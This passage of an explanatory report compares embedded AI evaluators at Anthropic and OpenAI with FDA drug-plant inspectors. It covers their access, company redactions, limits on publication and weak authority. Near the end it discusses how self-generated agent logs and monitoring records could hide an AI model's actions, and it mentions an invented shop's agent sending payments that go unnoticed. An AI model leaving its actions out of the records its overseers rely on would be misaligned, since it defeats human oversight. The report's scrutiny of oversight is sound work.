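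In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On October 15 the company announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six staff received company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

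Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. The company wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoning. The update also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, was unusually open about the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, writing that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

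| | FDA in a drug plant | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for entry | Law | The company's agreement | The company's agreement |
| Time on site | Usually days or weeks | Ongoing | Six weeks |
| Limits on publication | The agency decides what to black out | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
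| Strongest response to a bad finding | Seizure, import alert or a court order | A critical public report | A critical public report and a complaint to a board committee |

The evaluators may have more time and deeper access than the FDA. Its investigators had only five days at Wockhardt's Waluj plant in March 2013. METR's team can stay long enough to learn how Anthropic works, and Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking at training, tests and internal use. Both teams would still be there after a week in which the company was on its best behavior.

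The evaluators have much less power than the FDA once they find something. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

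A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not provide the redacted material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The FDA also blacks out much of the letters it makes public, but it holds the full evidence and can take it to court. Here the company under assessment decided what to remove, and the committee could not see the removed material.

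Anthropic's caution has some basis, because a company's secrets can also leak from an outside body that holds them. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers had stolen an access key it held for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believed that they reached nothing sensitive.

OpenAI's rules about its staff are harder to reconcile with the history of drug enforcement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would have made it hard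 for the executives who reported Able to do so, because the firm's management directed the fraud.

OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that no standards yet exist for such assessments. Apollo can also say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The confirmation rule protects against publishing rumours as fact, but the FDA acted on tips that firms had strong reasons to deny, and then checked them against records.

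Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but argued that it did not meet Altman's promise. He wrote that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors altogether, arguing that METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to refuse the audit.

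The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The point about independence is less decisive, because government employment doesn't guarantee independence either. FDA officials took bribes from generic drug companies in the 1980s. The difference is that prosecutors could charge those officials, and Congress could investigate the agency. METR has had some effect without legal power, since one of its reports prompted a parliamentary committee to write to Anthropic. But publicity works best on a company that cares about its reputation, and the drug firms with the worst records were often the least open.

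Much of what the evaluators read will be agent logs. Transluce expects a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers one large training run, including records of the model's behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI's systems presumably wrote these, so the evaluators could be in the same position as the inspectors who read Able's paper files and found them adequate. They could ask for a second record, such as the computing cluster's list of every job that used its machines, and check that each job has a transcript. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets anything beyond the access already agreed.

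A company like the invented shop, which only uses an agent someone else built, gets no visits from an embedded evaluator. The closest it has to an inspector is the accountant who audits its books. Accountants already compare a firm's ledger with its bank statements, so one might well find the three missing payments, but perhaps months later and with no reason to ask which version of the model had sent them.
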